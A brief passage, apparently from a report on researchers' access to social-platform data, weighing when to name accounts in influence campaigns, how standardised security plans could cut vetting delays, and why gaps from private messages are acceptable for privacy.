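| Publish totals, and name accounts only with evidence beyond shared opinions | People who merely agree with a campaign | Leads that other researchers could have followed |

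The vetting delay is probably the easiest of these problems to reduce without weakening privacy. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that such sensitive data need strict protection, but call for more standardisation. If regulators agreed on a standard security plan, universities could prepare it once and reuse it for each platform. The gap left by private messages is harder to avoid and should usually be accepted, because reading everyone's chats to count a few thousand rewordings would do more harm than leaving the count incomplete.
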